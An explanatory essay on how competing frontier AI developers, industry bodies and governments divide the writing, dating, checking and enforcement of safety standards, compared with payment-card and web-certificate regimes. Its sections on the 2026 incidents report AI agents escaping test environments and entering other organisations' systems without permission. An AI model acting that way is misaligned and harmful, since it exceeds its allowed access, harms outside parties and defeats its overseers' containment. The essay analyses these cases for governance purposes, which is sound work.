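# Dividing Responsibility for Safety Standards Among Competing AI Developers

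## Frontier AI developers and the bodies they form

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In 2026 these companies include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which sell to much the same customers. Their most capable models may help attackers break into computer systems or terrorists make biological weapons, so each company has published a policy on how it will look for such abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Since 2023 several of these companies have also worked together on safety practices. Turning that work into a real standard requires deciding who writes the rules, who says when each company will meet them, and who acts when a company does not.

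Much of the difficulty is that a developer pays for caution that mostly benefits others. If it holds a model back for another month of testing, it pays for the tests and loses sales to rivals that did not wait. The public faces a smaller risk of a serious accident, and the rivals enjoy a calmer market without spending anything. Suppose the month costs the developer $50 million, of which $10 million is testing and $40 million is business lost to competitors, and averts $200 million of expected harm, of which $20 million would have fallen on the developer. Society benefits, but the developer ends up $30 million worse off. If every competitor waits too, customers have no one to switch to, so each company keeps most of that business and pays $10 million to avoid at least $20 million of harm to itself. In this situation, which economists call a collective action problem, rivals who would each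 refuse to wait alone may all prefer a rule that makes everyone wait.

A rule does not remove the temptation to skip the tests. A company that signs up and then quietly skips them saves its $10 million and reaches customers a month before the others. The example also leaves out that some buyers reward caution. A bank or a hospital would rather not deal with a supplier whose model has just broken into somebody else's network. The size of that reward seems hard to estimate, but the larger it is, the less companies need a common rule to make them cautious.

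### Four kinds of industry body

Companies in older industries have faced the same problem and have usually set up an organisation to deal with it. One organisation can fit two labels, but the powers associated with each label differ a good deal.

A consortium is an organisation that competing companies found and fund to do shared work. One recent example develops open protocols for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In February the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members, which brought the total to 146, and by October membership had passed 300, according to a later release from the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The foundation advertises its governance as neutral, although the chair of its governing board works for Amazon's cloud business. It cannot make anyone use its protocols, but it mostly does not need to, because an agent that ignores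 them will have trouble connecting to tools that follow them. Safety rules lack this incentive, since a model that has not been through safety tests will usually work just as well for the customer. When a member of a consortium ignores a safety rule, the others can do little more than expel it or stop it from using a shared trademark. Consortia are nonetheless easy to start, and SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported the launch of another in July, this one to promote safety and security.

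A trade association represents an industry, mainly to governments. The Information Technology Industry Council, for instance, lobbies in Washington for large technology companies. A trade association can adopt a code of conduct and expel members who break it. But membership is voluntary, so a company that would lose from a strict code can resign and stop paying dues. This gives the association's staff a reason to keep the code mild.

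A standards development organisation writes technical standards through a formal procedure of drafts, comments and votes. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, not companies. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. ISO cannot force anyone to follow the standard, but a customer can write it into a contract and a legislature can write it into law. Courts or regulators can then enforce it against a company that falls short.

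A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and can discipline them, often under a public regulator. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for stockbrokers. It can fine a firm or bar a person from the trade, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker who dislikes a ruling cannot simply leave and keep trading. AI developers have no such membership duty. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies are planning a body on FINRA's model.

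### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier developers have organised as a consortium, the Frontier Model Forum. The chronology in its *Publications* begins with the Forum's launch on 26 July 2023. That October, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced its executive director. In February 2024 the Forum joined a consortium convened by the US government's AI Safety Institute. A first round of research grants from an AI Safety Fund followed in April, and Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May.

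The Frontier Model Forum describes itself on its home page as an "industry-supported non-profit" with three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance science and independent research, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The page does not give the members' dues or say who sits on the board. Both would help classify the Forum. A consortium can be called member-run if the companies it governs control its board or budget, and such a body deserves less trust as a rule-maker than an organisation with no stake in the market. The Forum looks very much like a member-run body, whatever its charter provides, because industry supports it and it describes its work as drawing on its member companies' expertise.

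The Forum's current membership is unclear. As of August 2026, its home page lists the original four companies but not Amazon or Meta. The two may have left, or the page may be incomplete, but the Forum's news list doesn't mention a departure.

The question has some practical importance because six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, on 29 September 2026. They also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Forum would be an obvious place to do so. Three of the six (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) are on the Forum's August list. Meta joined in 2024, but its current membership status is uncertain. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and SpaceX, the name under which the White House now lists Musk's AI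 business, do not appear among the Forum's members. If the signatories did coordinate through the Forum, at least two of them would depend on an organisation they do not belong to, while Microsoft, a founder of the Forum, would help shape standards under an accord it has not signed.

The Forum published 18 issue briefs between October 2023 and the end of July 2026, and five technical reports between April 2025 and February 2026. The early briefs defined basic terms such as "red teaming" (testing by simulated attack). Later ones covered how to measure training compute, the components of a safety policy, biological risk and, most recently, the security of AI agents. Six of the 18 were published in 2026, including one on 12 May about how developers should share information about risks and report incidents. The technical reports cover capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations, third-party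 assessments and advanced cyber risks.

None of this appears to bind anyone. A standard's requirements state what a developer must do or achieve, precisely enough for someone to check. The Forum calls its report on capability assessments a "snapshot of current practices", so it describes what companies already do. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in the title. Two others deal with thresholds, which could become part of a requirement if developers had to act on crossing them, but proposing a threshold in a brief does not oblige any company to adopt it. The conclusion that none of this is binding is an inference from titles and the Forum's account of its own work. It seems fairly safe, since the Forum would presumably have announced any binding rules its members had accepted.

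The nearest thing to an obligation is the information-sharing agreement that the Forum announced on 28 March 2025 and called the first of its kind. According to a February 2026 progress update, it covers threats to frontier AI and vulnerabilities in it. Such an agreement can help with the cost problem, because a weakness that one developer finds may well exist in a rival's model, and telling the rival takes little effort. But it does not require anyone to reach a given level of safety.

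Nobody can write a requirement without agreed terms and methods of measurement, so the Frontier Model Forum's work on them is useful. The Forum made roughly this case in April 2025, when it argued that consistent methods would let outsiders compare one company's assurances with another's. After three years, however, this work has produced a common vocabulary but no shared rules, and each developer still writes its own.

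### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic published the first well-known example in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to writing one. By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 major developers that had done so, including all six companies that later signed the White House accord.

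The documents have the same basic structure. Under each, the developer identifies severe risks, typically cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes markedly more dangerous. It then tests its models against the threshold, and if a model reaches it, the developer must strengthen safeguards or limit further development. The developer also assigns responsibility within the company for carrying out these steps, sometimes with outside assessors.

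Within that common structure, the Forum found significant variation, which the three best-known frameworks illustrate. The 2025 editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into ascending AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction, it had to apply the next level of protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, set two thresholds in each risk category. OpenAI needed adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reached "High", and also during development if the model reached "Critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined Critical Capability Levels and relied on early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reached them.

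Because of these differences, the same test result could oblige one company to tighten its security, lead another to hold back a release, and produce only an internal alert at the third. The companies also revise the documents often, without needing outside approval. Each developer chooses its own threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it, and competition gives it a commercial reason to judge generously. Publishing the policies helps a little because critics can compare a company's conduct with its stated policy, but it gives them no way to make the company comply.

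### From the summer's incidents to December 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 made it harder to rely on each company's private judgement. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond the environments meant to contain them. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk endorsed him, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to Axadle's *Britain's King Charles Warns of AI's "Existential Dangers"*. At about the same time, OpenAI promised to report its models' misbehaviour more systematically and published six previously undisclosed cases.

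Companies that kept racing while each acted alone welcomed the idea of slowing down together, which is roughly what the cost problem would predict. Their endorsements are weak evidence of commitment, since the companies gave up nothing by making them. The White House accord followed on 29 September.

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants, some by video, for a meeting that ended with the signing of the Paris call for AI safety and security. The signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, four civil society organisations, and executives of ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Britain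 and Japan took part in the meeting and the US Treasury secretary attended, but none of the three governments was an initial signatory. Google and Meta had not signed either, nor had China, as BetaKit pointed out. The call remains open to other signatories.

The Paris commitments are fairly specific about who does what. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers undertook to:

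- inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- make it possible for qualified independent experts to evaluate those systems;
- set up mechanisms to interrupt a system's operation;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating risks, particularly malicious use and loss of control, and to publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository. They also agreed to improve early warning and the reporting of serious incidents.

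Some of this comes close to a requirement. An inspector could check whether a company has a working way to shut a model down and, once somebody defines "qualified" and "independent", whether it has given the right people access. But the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable for implementation or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could follow different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that the common framework may be looser than it sounds.

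On 3 December 2026, the White House and the accord's six signatories set deadlines of the end of December 2026 and the end of January 2027 for some of the accord's controls, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The Dumfries House Principles appeared the next day. King Charles III had brought AI executives together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with transatlantic relations, coordinated the drafting with companies, governments, universities and civil society groups. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories.

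The ten principles range widely. Several concern safety: capabilities that could cause grave or irreversible harm should undergo rigorous testing; AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", in the wording quoted by Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*; and human beings should remain responsible for decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or liberty. Others deal with the environment, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, satisfying work, and education for the young and the disadvantaged. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) explained that the drafters did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system. A developer could sign all ten principles without changing anything it does, because they do not specify which tests count as "rigorous testing", which models must undergo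 them, or by when. LaCasse described it as unclear how binding the principles are.

The various efforts of 2023 to 2026 also have different participants:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Paris call (initial signatories) | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
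| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Joined 2024; current status unclear | Yes | No | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon | Joined 2024; current status unclear | No | No | Unconfirmed |
| Nvidia | No sign of membership | Yes | No | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No sign of membership | Yes | No | Unconfirmed |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have clearly joined all four arrangements. The accord is the only one that definitely includes SpaceX and the only one without Microsoft.

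## Requirements, tests and dates as separate parts of a standard

The agreements of autumn 2026 all contain pieces of a standard, but none of them is complete. A standard that reliably changes what a company does has six parts:

- a scope, meaning the companies, models and situations it covers;
- a requirement that someone can check;
- a conformity test, the agreed way of finding out whether a developer meets the requirement;
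- a date on which the duty begins;
- an issuer for each part, who publishes it and answers for it;
- a consequence for a company that fails.

Suppose a country requires every frontier developer, from 1 March 2027, to report any serious incident involving its models to a national AI office within 72 hours of discovering it. Once a year, inspectors from the office compare each developer's internal logs with its reports and fine any developer that has left something out. This rule has all six parts of a standard, and removing them one at a time makes it clearer what each is for.

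### A 72-hour reporting rule with parts missing

If a standard doesn't define its scope, companies can argue about whether it covers a given model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, this incident, others at Anthropic and one in Australia all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. A rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied to any of them.

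The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023 had a scope clause. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is not clear whether that frontier is fixed at July 2023 or moves with each release. If it is fixed, the clause soon covered almost every serious new model, but if it moves, a company that kept slightly behind the leader would never be covered. The word "overall" also excludes a model that is mediocre in general but unusually good at hacking.

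The requirement in the example depends heavily on how "serious" is defined. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into nonpublic files on a Medicare statistics portal. A government review later found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. The incident is serious if the definition is based on unauthorised access, but arguably not if it is based on harm to individuals. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. This prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force, so officials evidently thought it serious, although it is hard to say whom it harmed.

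The starting point of the 72 hours also matters. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the 72 hours started when the attack ended, they ran out on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. If they started at discovery, OpenAI had until 23 July. Starting at discovery is fairer, but it gives a company some reason not to look hard for incidents.

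The American government has so far asked for prompt reporting without setting a deadline in hours. In October the leaders of the task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that comes forward after a week cannot tell whether it has complied. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. That system may supply the missing definitions.

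Reporting rules are also unusually hard to test. If one developer reports nine incidents in a year and another reports none, the second may have safer models or may not be reporting its incidents. Counting reports could therefore reward a company for failing to report. An inspector has to look at records the company did not choose to send, such as logs of what its agents did during evaluations, or stage a harmless incident and see whether the company reports it. Without such a test, the public learns mainly about the incidents that victims notice themselves.

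In the example, the 72 hours are part of the requirement, and the date is 1 March 2027, when the duty begins. If the rule had no date, a company could sincerely support it and still spend years "working towards" it. A date can also come too soon. In June the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. A few weeks' notice might have allowed a narrower response, but officials who feared an open security hole had a reason not to give it.

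Naming an issuer settles who may change each part and who has to answer questions about it. In the example the state issues everything, but the work can be split. Biometric Update describes an emerging division in which international standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments impose and enforce duties, and independent evaluators check compliance, though the exact split remains unsettled. If the law instead demanded prompt reporting but let each developer define "serious", a developer could narrow its definition after a bad month and stay compliant. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, observes a shift in this direction, with providers increasingly setting the standards for their own systems in place of regulators.

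When breaking a rule has no consequence, a developer that reports an incident is worse off than one that conceals it, because only the first gets bad press. Even so, a missing consequence probably does less damage than a missing requirement, because journalists and customers can shame a company for breaking a rule only if the rule is definite enough to be broken.

### Dates for plans and dates for results

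A common date applies to every company in scope. If all developers must begin reporting incidents on 1 March, none of them gains by waiting, and outsiders can easily check who is late. But the date usually has to suit the slowest company. If each company sets its own date, one might promise to begin in February and another in September. This lets a well-prepared company move first, but for seven months it alone has to publish embarrassing incidents. Outsiders also have to track several dates, which the companies may revise at different times.

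It also matters whether a date applies to a plan or to the action planned. A developer that promises only to publish a plan for incident reporting by 1 March, rather than to report incidents from that date, can keep its promise without ever reporting one. Plans are still useful, because a company will find it awkward to miss a date it has put in writing, and anyone who compares several plans can see which company is slow. But plans take little effort to write, and a series of dates for publishing them can create an impression of progress when no model has become any safer. Dates for hiring people or signing contracts fall in between, because these steps cost real money but do not guarantee a result.

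### The text of the White House accord

The full title of the accord of 29 September 2026 is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) refer to it by the second half, which can make one agreement look like two. The term "super intelligence" is also misleading, because here it means AI in general rather than a machine cleverer than all humans. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred name for AI. On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to use it.

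Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that nearly two dozen technology executives attended the White House lunch that produced the accord. Six of them signed it alongside Trump: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI) and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The accord consists of one page of text and one page of signatures.

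Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and the possibility that a model may hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
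3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports from inside and outside the company and ensures that it deals with the problems.

The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

National Law Review notes that banks and public companies already use much the same structure, with management's controls at the bottom and the board at the top. It also sees an advantage in leaving the technical details open, since regulators often know less about the models than the developers do, and a rule that prescribed every safeguard could quickly go out of date. This seems right, but the auditor of a public company checks its accounts against detailed accounting rules written by somebody else. The accord gives AI auditors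 no comparable rules. It does not specify who counts as independent, what methods auditors should use, whether the public will see the results, or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

In September, the accord had a rough scope and the outline of a test. Its requirement was too loose for a company to fail, because it called for "robust" controls without defining how robust they must be. Its issuers were the president and the companies it governs. It had no dates or legal penalties, and Eastland notes that even the four layers were only something companies "should" implement.

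Under the accord's four layers, each company relies on its own team, auditor and board, and no layer gives a signatory the job of inspecting a rival. Trump therefore misdescribed the arrangement when he told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Zuckerberg's description, "this is a start", quoted by Duball, was more modest and more accurate. The regular meetings that the signatories promised could bring some mutual scrutiny, but the accord has no rules for sharing audit results there.

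### The dates agreed on 3 December

The accord had no deadlines for its first nine weeks. On 3 December the chairs of the task force and representatives of the six companies set dates for what Semafor called the "four central goals". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the Semafor report. The table combines the extracts from the White House statement that CNA published with the fuller summary in Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

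| Due | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical internal controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | "Will aim" to |

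The same four dates apply to all six companies. The dates for the controls themselves should appear in the roadmaps and will presumably differ between companies. It is not entirely clear how much the roadmaps must contain. CNA describes the second step as announcing a process to implement internal controls, which might not include dates. Folha de Pernambuco describes a roadmap and a timeline for critical areas that include cybersecurity and biosecurity. The more specific version is probably right, because *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions roadmaps in those two areas. In that case, each company has to give the public a timetable by the end of the year.

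None of the four dates is a deadline for having working controls. Faisal points out that the companies have no fixed date for completing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has met its deadline, even if the auditor does not start until the summer.

The board committee is supposed to review compliance with the accord, but its meeting and the minimum standards are due on the same day. If the committee meets in mid-January, it may have no standards to use. It could confirm that the company has hired an auditor and published a roadmap, but those checks don't need a committee of directors.

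The signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, although neither SpaceX nor Nvidia was on the Forum's August membership list. Folha de Pernambuco reports that they also stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing the internal controls. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors before there is an agreed method for auditing those controls.

### Common standards or six separate ones

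By the January deadline, the six companies could produce one shared set of minimum standards or six separate sets. The best evidence, a sentence from the White House statement quoted by CNA, suggests separate sets. In it, the signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls". In ordinary corporate usage, an internal standard is one that a company adopts for its own staff. The statement also uses "internal" for each company's own safety team and controls.

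The word "minimum" is weak evidence for the other reading. A minimum is most useful when several companies share it, and the Forum would give them a place to draft one, but a company can also set a minimum for its own product teams. Six sets is the more likely reading, although it rests largely on one adjective. The sentence would fit equally well if the companies wrote a common text and each adopted it internally.

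When companies set their own requirements, their audit results may not be comparable. Suppose one company's standard requires staff to review every case in which an agent tries to leave its test environment, while another's requires them to review a monthly sample of 5% of such cases. Both companies could pass their audits. A hospital choosing between them would learn that each does what it promised, but not which is more careful.

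### Timelines before standards

The roadmaps are due a month before the standards, no matter who writes the standards. So the companies must announce when their controls will be in place before they have settled what those controls must achieve.

There is a reasonable case for this order. Much of the work is the same whatever the standards require. Every company will need trained staff, records of what its agents do, a contract with an auditor and a way to stop a model that gets into someone else's network. After the incidents of the summer, a company would have little excuse for waiting for agreed wording before starting on these. Early roadmaps also help whoever drafts the standards. If five companies promise to monitor all their agents by April and the sixth says December, the drafters learn that April is probably feasible and that the sixth company needs either help or pressure. This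 order also prevents anyone from delaying the work by dragging out the drafting.

The government's calendar may be another reason. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan. The window closes on 12 February 2027, so standards that arrive by the end of January would give officials a short time to look at them before then.

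However, setting a date for an unwritten rule doesn't commit a developer to much, because nobody knows yet how much work the rule will require. Suppose a developer announces in December that it will have an incident-reporting procedure running by June. If the standard adopted in January defines a serious incident as one in which somebody dies, the developer has almost nothing to build. If the definition includes every unauthorised entry into an outside system, the developer has to monitor all of its evaluations, and it may be impossible to do that by June.

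When the standard arrives, a developer struggling to meet it can either push back its own date or keep the date and argue for the narrow definition. Arguing for the narrow definition is worse for the public because it weakens the rule while the developer still appears to be on time. It is also easier if the developers write the standards themselves, because each company could then press for a standard that matches what its roadmap already says it can deliver.

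Writing the roadmaps a month before the standards does little harm if the companies update them in February, but the reported dates do not include one for revised roadmaps. The order seems sensible for hiring and monitoring, which the companies need in any case, and poor for any control whose cost depends on a definition in the standards. Reversing the order would still leave the companies without a deadline for meeting the standards.

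### The Seoul commitments of 2024

An earlier agreement also set a common deadline but let each company write its own content. The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company was to set its own thresholds for when a model's risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them.

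About two months after the deadline, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 published frameworks, ten of them from the 16 companies that originally signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two came from companies that had not signed there, Nvidia and Magic, a developer of AI coding tools. The six signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Forum was counting "major" developers, so it may have left out a framework from a smaller one.

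Ten out of 16 is a fair result for a voluntary promise, but the deadline did not produce all ten frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs when they signed, so at most seven of the original signatories wrote one because of the Seoul promise. The number could be lower, since some of the seven might have written one anyway. The Forum's count does not include publication dates, so it does not show how many of the seven met the deadline.

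The results were hard to compare, as the differences between the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks showed. The companies had a common date for publishing a document, and most published one. But the documents differed on the points that matter most to an outsider because the companies had no common requirement.

If each company writes its own version of the minimum standards due in January 2027, they will probably turn out much the same way. The six signatories of the accord do have a head start, since they can build on their existing frameworks. They are also due to have external auditors, who can at least compare a company's conduct with its written promises. But the audits give a company a new reason to promise little, because it is more likely to fail if its own standard is demanding.

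## Payment cards, web certificates and the EU AI Act

Under the White House accord, each signatory will probably write its own requirements and choose most of its own dates. The payment card and web certificate industries have divided these jobs among several organisations for about twenty years. The European Union tried its own way of dividing them in the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose.

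| | Payment cards | Web certificates | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | PCI Security Standards Council | Certificate authorities and browser makers, by vote | EU legislators in outline, European standards bodies in detail |
| Who sets the dates | The Council for its standard, card brands for their own programmes | The same vote, or a browser maker acting alone | EU legislators |
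| Who checks | Accredited assessors, or the shop itself | Auditors, browser software and anyone who reads the public logs | Usually the company itself, sometimes an outside body, with national authorities above them |
| Who punishes | Card brands, through the banks | Each browser maker | National authorities |

### Payment cards

When thieves steal card data from a shop and use it to buy things elsewhere, the banks that issued the cards bear much of the loss. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain a single security standard for every organisation that handles card data. Competitors founded the council, as they did the Frontier Model Forum, but the card brands control it and mostly make rules for other businesses, such as shops and payment processors.

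The Council trains and accredits assessors but does not impose penalties. Each card brand decides how a shop must prove that it complies and what happens if it fails to comply. For instance, a shop with more than six million Visa transactions a year normally needs an annual assessment, while most smaller shops fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. When a shop fails to comply, the brand charges the bank that processes the shop's card payments, and the bank usually recovers the money from the shop under their contract. In the worst case, the shop can no longer take cards.

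The Council itself set the main dates for version 4 of the standard, although people often describe the system as one in which the Council writes the rules and the brands set the deadlines. It published the new version on 31 March 2022 and kept the old one valid until 31 March 2024, so companies had two years to switch. The Council counted 64 new requirements. Thirteen applied as soon as a company was assessed under version 4. The other 51, which were harder to meet, were optional "best practices" until 31 March 2025.

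The Council kept the 2025 deadline but eased the requirements for some online shops. Two of the delayed requirements concerned malicious scripts, which criminals plant on payment pages to copy card numbers. In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the Council dropped both from the questionnaire for shops that outsource all their card processing. These shops instead had to confirm that their sites were not susceptible to such attacks. The Council seems to have relaxed the requirements to keep the deadline, although there was a reasonable argument for doing so, since a small shop may know little about the scripts its payment page runs.

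The Council had earlier postponed a deadline without changing the requirement itself. In April 2015 it gave companies until June 2016 to stop using some outdated encryption, and that December it extended the deadline by two years.

Disputes with the card brands are more often about money. After criminals broke into the network of Genesco, an American shoe and clothing retailer, Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million, which the banks passed on to Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that Visa had no proper basis for the charges. Genesco did not sue the Council, because the Council had only written the standard. Separating rule-writing from enforcement protects the people who draft the rules from pressure over individual penalties. It also means a shop may pass its assessment and still have to argue with a card brand about whether it complied.

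### Web certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a file confirming that the site controls its web address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files, often for a fee. A browser accepts a certificate only if it trusts the authority that issued it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of trusted authorities and set their own conditions for joining it.

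Certificate authorities and browser makers write a common set of conditions, the Baseline Requirements, in a group called the CA/Browser Forum. Under the forum's *Bylaws*, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and 50% plus one of the votes cast by "certificate consumers", who are mainly browser makers. Abstentions don't count. The bylaws give the group "no regulatory or industry powers" over its members. Authorities follow the requirements because browser makers have made them a condition for staying on their lists of trusted authorities.

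For most of a decade the members argued about how long a certificate should last. Long-lived certificates are convenient for website owners, who replace them less often, but they can remain valid after the facts they certify have changed. If a company sells its web address, the old owner may still hold a valid certificate and could use it to impersonate the new owner. Long lifetimes also slow down security fixes. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) reports that phasing out certificates that relied on MD5, a broken cryptographic method, took five years because some were valid for that long.

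The burdens and benefits fall on different parties. Browser makers want to protect their users and do not have to replace any certificates. Certificate authorities have to keep website owners happy, many of whom still replaced certificates by hand in the 2010s.

### The failed ballots of 2017 and 2019

In early 2017, the maximum lifetime of a web certificate was 39 months. Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed cutting it to 398 days, or about 13 months, from that August. Certificate authorities rejected the proposal by 24 votes to one, and browser makers split 2–2 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot 185*, 2017). Google and Mozilla voted for it, Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 against, and Apple abstained. The members then compromised on 825 days.

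In *Draft Ballot 185*, Medin (2017) spoke for Symantec, then a large certificate authority, during the debate. He asked why companies that thought long-lived certificates endangered their users were bringing the matter to an industry forum when they could enforce their own policy. He may have meant this as a debating point, but it fairly described the power that browser makers already had.

Sleevi tried again in 2019, with support from Apple and from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates. He argued that authorities sometimes misread the rules and that the mistakes lasted too long. An authority could reuse its check of a website for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so an error might survive for four and a half years. Limiting each period to 398 days would cut this to a little over two years. Sleevi also moved the starting date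 from March to April 2020, because some customers froze changes to their computer systems until the end of February.

The browser side now voted seven to none in favor, but 11 authorities voted yes, 20 voted no and two abstained, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). The proposal needed two-thirds of the authorities' votes and got 35%. In *Ballot SC22*, a blog post from the last hour of voting, Helme thought the authorities had moved somewhat since 2017, but nowhere near enough.

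In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained why Entrust Datacard, another authority, voted no. He called the security problems hypothetical and complained that nobody had thoroughly analysed the benefits. He also cited polls of website owners. Among the customers who answered a poll by DigiCert, a large authority, 81% opposed the change and 70% used no automation to replace certificates. These figures come from companies with an interest in the result, and customers who dislike a change may be more likely to answer. Even so, they suggest that the objection was more than an excuse, because an organisation with thousands of certificates and no automation would have had to do a lot of extra work.

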